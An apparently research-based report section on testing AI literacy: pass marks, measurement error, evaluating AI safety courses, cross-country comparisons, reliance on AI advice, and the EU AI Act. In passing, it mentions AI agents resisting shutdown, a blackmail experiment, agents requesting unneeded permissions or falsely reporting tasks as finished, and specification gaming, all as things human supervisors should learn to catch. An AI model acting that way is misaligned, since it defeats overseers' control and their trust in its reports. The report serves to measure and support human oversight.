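Explaining a bill is a more natural task for legislators. The closest study, *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI system that helps people understand legislation. The 24 participants, aged 18 to 24, worked with a New York law on automated hiring and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. In the main version of the study, they read each text alone for three minutes and explored it with the AI system for nine. The system was then hidden, and they had seven minutes to answer five questions aloud, such as what the bill is about, whom it might affect and what they would make clearer.

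The researchers sorted participants' answers by theme but did not score them, so the study can't show how well anyone understood the bills. Two people did separately score 97 of the AI system's answers from 0 to 4 for correctness and other qualities. Their scores for each quality were identical about 95% of the time and never differed by more than one point. A similar scale might work for people's explanations, but assessors would probably disagree more because spoken answers are less tidy.

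One participant's answer shows how such scoring would differ from multiple choice. The participant noticed that the chatbot bill requires companies to keep certain data for at least 60 days but does not require them to delete it afterward. A marker could give one point each for naming a real provision, describing it correctly and identifying something it leaves open. This answer would earn all three. A multiple-choice item could ask what the bill requires after 60 days, with "Companies must delete the data" as a wrong option. That item would be faster to mark, but it would draw every test-taker's attention to the gap.

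The spoken answer is not clear evidence of what the participant understood either, because the participant found the gap by following a question that the AI system suggested. An examiner could check for this by asking how the bill would apply to a case the system had not mentioned. Politicians are also practiced at speaking fluently about subjects they know little about. Marking transcripts against a list of required points would help examiners avoid mistaking fluency for knowledge.

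Most public surveys can't use spoken explanations because marking them takes too much work, but this is much less of a problem here. If 40 legislators each spoke for seven minutes, two markers could each listen to every recording once in a little over nine hours combined.

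## What scores can be used to claim

People use test scores to claim that someone is literate, that a course worked, that one group knows more than another, or that a person will use AI safely. Evidence that supports one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a test can rank people well and still have an arbitrary pass mark.

### Declaring people literate

AI2 set the pass mark of its 2021 quiz at 60%. How much knowledge that requires depends on how hard the questions are. *Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for judges of medical exams, warns that competent students can fail if the questions are hard, and students who are not competent can pass if they are easy.

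The Angoff method, which dates from 1971, bases the pass mark on the test's questions. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a borderline person, someone who knows only just enough for the purpose of the test. Each judge then estimates, for every question, what share of borderline people would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is the average across judges.

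The University of Edinburgh's *Brief Instructions for Modified Angoff* (2024) recommends five to ten judges for exams in the later years of a medical degree. The judges discuss any item on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2, look at real results if they have any, and then estimate again independently.

Suppose a company is deciding who may supervise an AI agent that pays invoices. Its judges describe the borderline person as someone who notices common failures but sometimes misreads safety test results.

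*Illustration only: invented second-round estimates for five items*

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot can invent a court case | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A familiar voice on the phone may be a fake | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Why an invoice agent might resist shutdown | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| What the blackmail experiment shows | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
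| What 5,000 clean test runs prove | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 3.20 |

In the first round, judge D gave the last item an estimate of 0.15. With four options, random guessing would produce 0.25, so a lower estimate makes sense only if a wrong option attracts borderline people. Judge D had forgotten about guessing and then raised the estimate.

The pass mark is 3.2 out of 5, or 64%. On a 20-item test with the same mix of items, the pass mark would be 12.8, so people would need 13 correct answers. If the company replaced the two easiest items with two as hard as the last one, the mark would drop to 2.3 out of 5, or 46%. A conventional mark of 60% would not change, so most borderline people would fail the harder test.

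Nobody can check a pass mark against a true value. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text, quotes the measurement specialist Jaeger, who says that a right answer may exist only in the judges' minds. Another specialist, Cizek, defines standard setting as properly following a rational set of rules. The company can therefore claim that qualified judges set its mark by a sound procedure, but not that literacy begins at 13 points.

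Even a well-chosen cutoff score will misclassify some people, because scores contain error. The table uses the standard error of about 1.6 points from the earlier 20-item test example. A person's "true level" is the average score they would get over many equally hard versions of the test.

| True level | Chance of scoring at least 13 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 11 | 18% |
| 12 | 38% |
| 13 | 62% |
| 14 | 82% |
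| 15 | 94% |

If a test has a reliability of 0.70 and its pass mark is close to the group's average score, about 18% of people will get the wrong result, and about 25% would get a different result on a second version of the test. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would cut the 18% to about 10%. For this reason, test makers should report the standard error near each pass mark, according to the testing standards reprinted in *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025).

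The company could retest everybody who scores between 11 and 15. It could also raise the pass mark if it considers accepting a bad supervisor worse than rejecting a good one. With a pass mark of 15, a person with a true level of 12 would pass 6% of the time, but a person with a true level of 14 would fail 62% of the time.

The company also has to decide whether a high total is enough to pass. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer* lists the choice between compensatory scoring, in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and conjunctive scoring, which requires a minimum in each. A supervisor who knows a lot about chatbot errors and nothing about loss of control could pass under compensatory scoring. Conjunctive scoring would prevent this, but if a part had only four items, meeting its minimum would depend mostly on luck.

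Verí concludes that research on existing measures has not established a pass mark for the workplace, and proposes separate results for knowledge, checking of AI output, reliance on AI and practical performance.

### Showing that a course worked

The best-known providers of AI safety courses have mostly measured participants' careers and opinions. In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the British nonprofit BlueDot Impact reports that 18 of the course's 342 participants worked in AI safety when it began and 123 did about two years later. The evaluation reports no test of knowledge and has no comparison group. In 2022, BlueDot did not know who was doing the readings. The figures are also weak evidence of the course's effect on careers, since 85 of the 105 newcomers to the field already wanted to work in it when they applied.

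This is normal for the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programs, found that none had published a comparison group. It suggests comparing people who narrowly got into a program with people who narrowly missed out. The same comparison would also show a program's effect on knowledge if both groups took a test, but many programs admit only a few dozen people at a time, so they would have to pool their results.

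The Center for AI Safety gave an exam in its ten-week summer course in 2022, and Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students mostly did well. Their results don't show how much they learned from the course, because 66% of the graduates had already read a book on AI safety. Grades were not significantly related to having taken an earlier course on the subject, but this is only slightly reassuring, because with 63 graduates only a large difference would have been detectable.

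Woodside's survey also found that 44 of the 63 graduates had come to see AI safety as a more important problem. This result measures a change in opinion rather than knowledge. Another 41 students had dropped out and were not in the survey. If none of them had come to see AI safety as more important, the share among all 104 students would be 42%, down from 70% among graduates.

University courses on AI more broadly often rely on self-ratings. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a course on responsible AI in which the average self-rating rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group of 12 people and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another of 18. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 26 students surveyed after the course agreed that they had mastered its contents. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a course with a lecture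 on alignment and existential threats. The course had quizzes, but they were meant to keep a mostly remote audience attentive.

Self-ratings have an extra problem as measures of change. In *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026), participants' average self-rating of technical knowledge rose from 3.72 before the course to 6.76 after it. When participants re-rated their starting knowledge at the end, they rated it lower than they had at the start. The paper takes this as a sign that they learned even more than the first comparison suggests. It may instead mean that their idea of "knowing a lot" had changed, in which case the two averages are not on the same scale.

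Using two different measures causes a similar problem. In *The World of AI* (2025), students' scores for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5, but the first figure comes from a survey before the course and the second from final presentations. The presentations may have been easier to score well on.

A sound evaluation would test people's knowledge before and after the course. To avoid repeating questions, the evaluator can write two parallel versions of the test and randomly choose which half of the class gets which version first. Any difference in difficulty between the versions then cancels out in the average.

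The evaluation also needs a comparison group. The evaluator can create one without turning anybody away by randomly assigning some applicants to a later course. The UK government did this for a course that trained civil servants to teach evaluation methods, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report*. That trial measured knowledge as well as confidence.

*Illustration only: invented average scores on an AI safety test*

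| Group | Before | After | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 50% | 66% | 16 points | 0.32 |
| Waiting list | 50% | 54% | 4 points | 0.08 |

The best estimate of the course's effect is 16 − 4 = 12 points. Normalized gain, which physics teachers often use with concept inventories, is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

normalized gain = (after − before) / (100 − before)

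Normalized gain, the improvement in a score divided by the most it could have improved, helps when comparing classes that started at different levels, but it is misleading for individuals. On a 20-item test, someone who rises from 90% to 95% has a normalized gain of 0.5 from one more correct answer, while someone who rises from 40% to 55% has a gain of only 0.25 from three more.

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and scores from the two sittings correlate at 0.70, the 12-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points with 100 people in each group and about 8 points with 18 in each.

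The comparison group matters most when a course admits people because they scored badly. On a test with an average of 13 and a reliability of 0.70, people who scored 8 would average about 9.5 on a second version even without teaching, because some of them had been unlucky the first time.

To measure retention, the evaluator can test both groups again after, say, three months. The waiting-list group must not start the course until after that test, or it can no longer serve as a comparison.

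A teacher who has seen the test may also drill students on its examples. To detect this, the evaluator can keep some items secret and base them on unfamiliar cases. If scores rise by 30 points on the boat-race example taught in class but by only 3 points on a new case of specification gaming, students have learned the example but little about the general concept.

### Comparing countries and groups

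Comparing countries requires items that are equally hard for equally knowledgeable people in every language. If a translation makes four of 20 items easier by 15 percentage points each, that country's average will rise by 0.6 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 3. This can happen even when translators make no mistakes. For example, if a language has no technical word for "alignment", the translator may have to explain the concept, which the English item only names.

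The makeup of a sample can affect average scores as much as the wording of the questions. Suppose that in each of two countries, engineers average 70% and everybody else averages 50%. If engineers make up 40% of the first country's sample and 20% of the second's, the overall averages will be 58% and 54%, even though people in the same line of work know the same amount in both countries.

Hornberger and colleagues compared German, British and American students. Because the German sample contained more engineering students, they controlled for discipline, along with age, gender and education. The German lead of 0.50 over the British students has a margin of error of only about 0.11, but that margin covers only chance error, not error from unrepresentative samples.

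One likely reason for the German lead is that 26.5% of the German students had taken a course on AI, compared with 15.8% of the British and 14.0% of the Americans. If those courses mainly taught the terms in the test, the scores may overstate how much better the German students understand AI. British and American students reported more experience with ethics, so a test with more items on social risks might have produced a smaller gap.

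Ranking the three groups by self-ratings instead of test scores would have reversed their order. The German students were the least confident in their AI abilities, and the Americans, who had the lowest average test score, were the most confident.

Before claiming that people in one country understand AI safety better than people in another, researchers should also check that the gap in scores remains among test-takers who passed attention checks and were supervised.

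### Predicting how people behave

Most of the evidence on whether AI literacy leads to safer conduct comes from questionnaires. The Flinders University study *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* developed a scale with three parts: vigilance about what to believe, keeping control of one's own thinking, and coping when AI fails. In the first phase, with 311 students, the researchers found a modest link between AI literacy and scores on the scale. In the second phase, they used answers from another 241 people to check whether the scale has three parts, which makes the questionnaire more credible but doesn't test the link again. People who like to think of themselves as careful may also describe themselves that way regardless of how they behave.

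Self-ratings and objective tests of AI literacy may lead to opposite conclusions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their AI literacy higher relied more on an AI assistant's advice. The paper contrasts this with earlier research using objective tests, in which people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI. It suggests that the self-ratings partly reflected confidence. An employer who used self-ratings to find cautious staff might therefore select people who rely more on AI.

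Relying more on AI can be better, because AI advice is often right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review studies of reliance on AI and find that measures of trust do not show whether that reliance is appropriate. To learn that, researchers have to compare how people respond to good and bad advice.

*Illustration only: invented responses to 20 pieces of AI advice, half of them wrong*

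| Person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| Eli | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| Fay | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 15 of 20 |

Only Fay is good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Eli accepts half as much wrong advice as Dana but makes just as many mistakes overall, because he also rejects correct advice. A course that turned Dana into Eli would have made her more suspicious without improving her judgment.

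The relationship between literacy and reliance may also be curved. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. A single correlation could then be close to zero even though literacy and reliance are related, so researchers should analyze the three groups separately.

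Experiments on teaching have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. In a 2025 preprint it cites, a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. It is too early to assume that a course that raises test scores also changes behavior.

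To support a claim about safe conduct, researchers could give staff a knowledge test and, some weeks later, observe how they respond at work when, for example, an AI agent asks for a permission it doesn't need or reports a task as finished when it isn't. Even with a correlation of 0.30, a person in the top half on the test would have only about a 60% chance of being in the top half on conduct. That result might justify offering more training to low scorers, but not letting high scorers work without checks.

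### What the EU AI Act requires

European employers might want scores because of Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required organizations that provide AI systems or use them in their work to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening this requirement. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the proposal as replacing the duty on organizations with encouragement.

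Parliament and the member states kept the duty but softened it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organizations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who work with AI on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, how they will use the AI systems, and who will be affected. Under a new sentence in the law, organizations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The official reasons for the change include the burden on small firms. The new wording took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

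Article 4 has never required a test. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A on the original wording, said that employers did not have to measure what employees know or obtain certificates. The German regulator's guidance on the new wording, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, gives similar advice. It recommends keeping records of training and regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives. A test would be one way to evaluate the training, but employees passing it would not prove that the organization had complied.

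Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission points to Article 26, under which organizations that use such systems must make sure the staff involved have enough training to handle them and provide human oversight. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) note in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the amendment did not change this duty. They propose a record of awareness training for all staff, system-specific training for regular users, and a documented competence assessment for people who oversee high-risk systems. They found no published evidence that any program achieves the goal of Article 4, and want a validated measure before anyone introduces certificates.

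The amended article also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, to recommend common objectives that take European competence frameworks into account. The law's preamble gives two examples of these frameworks. One is the school framework by the OECD and the European Union, and none of its 19 competences covers loss of control. A test based only on that framework could show an employer whether staff check a chatbot's answers, but not whether they know when to stop an AI agent.
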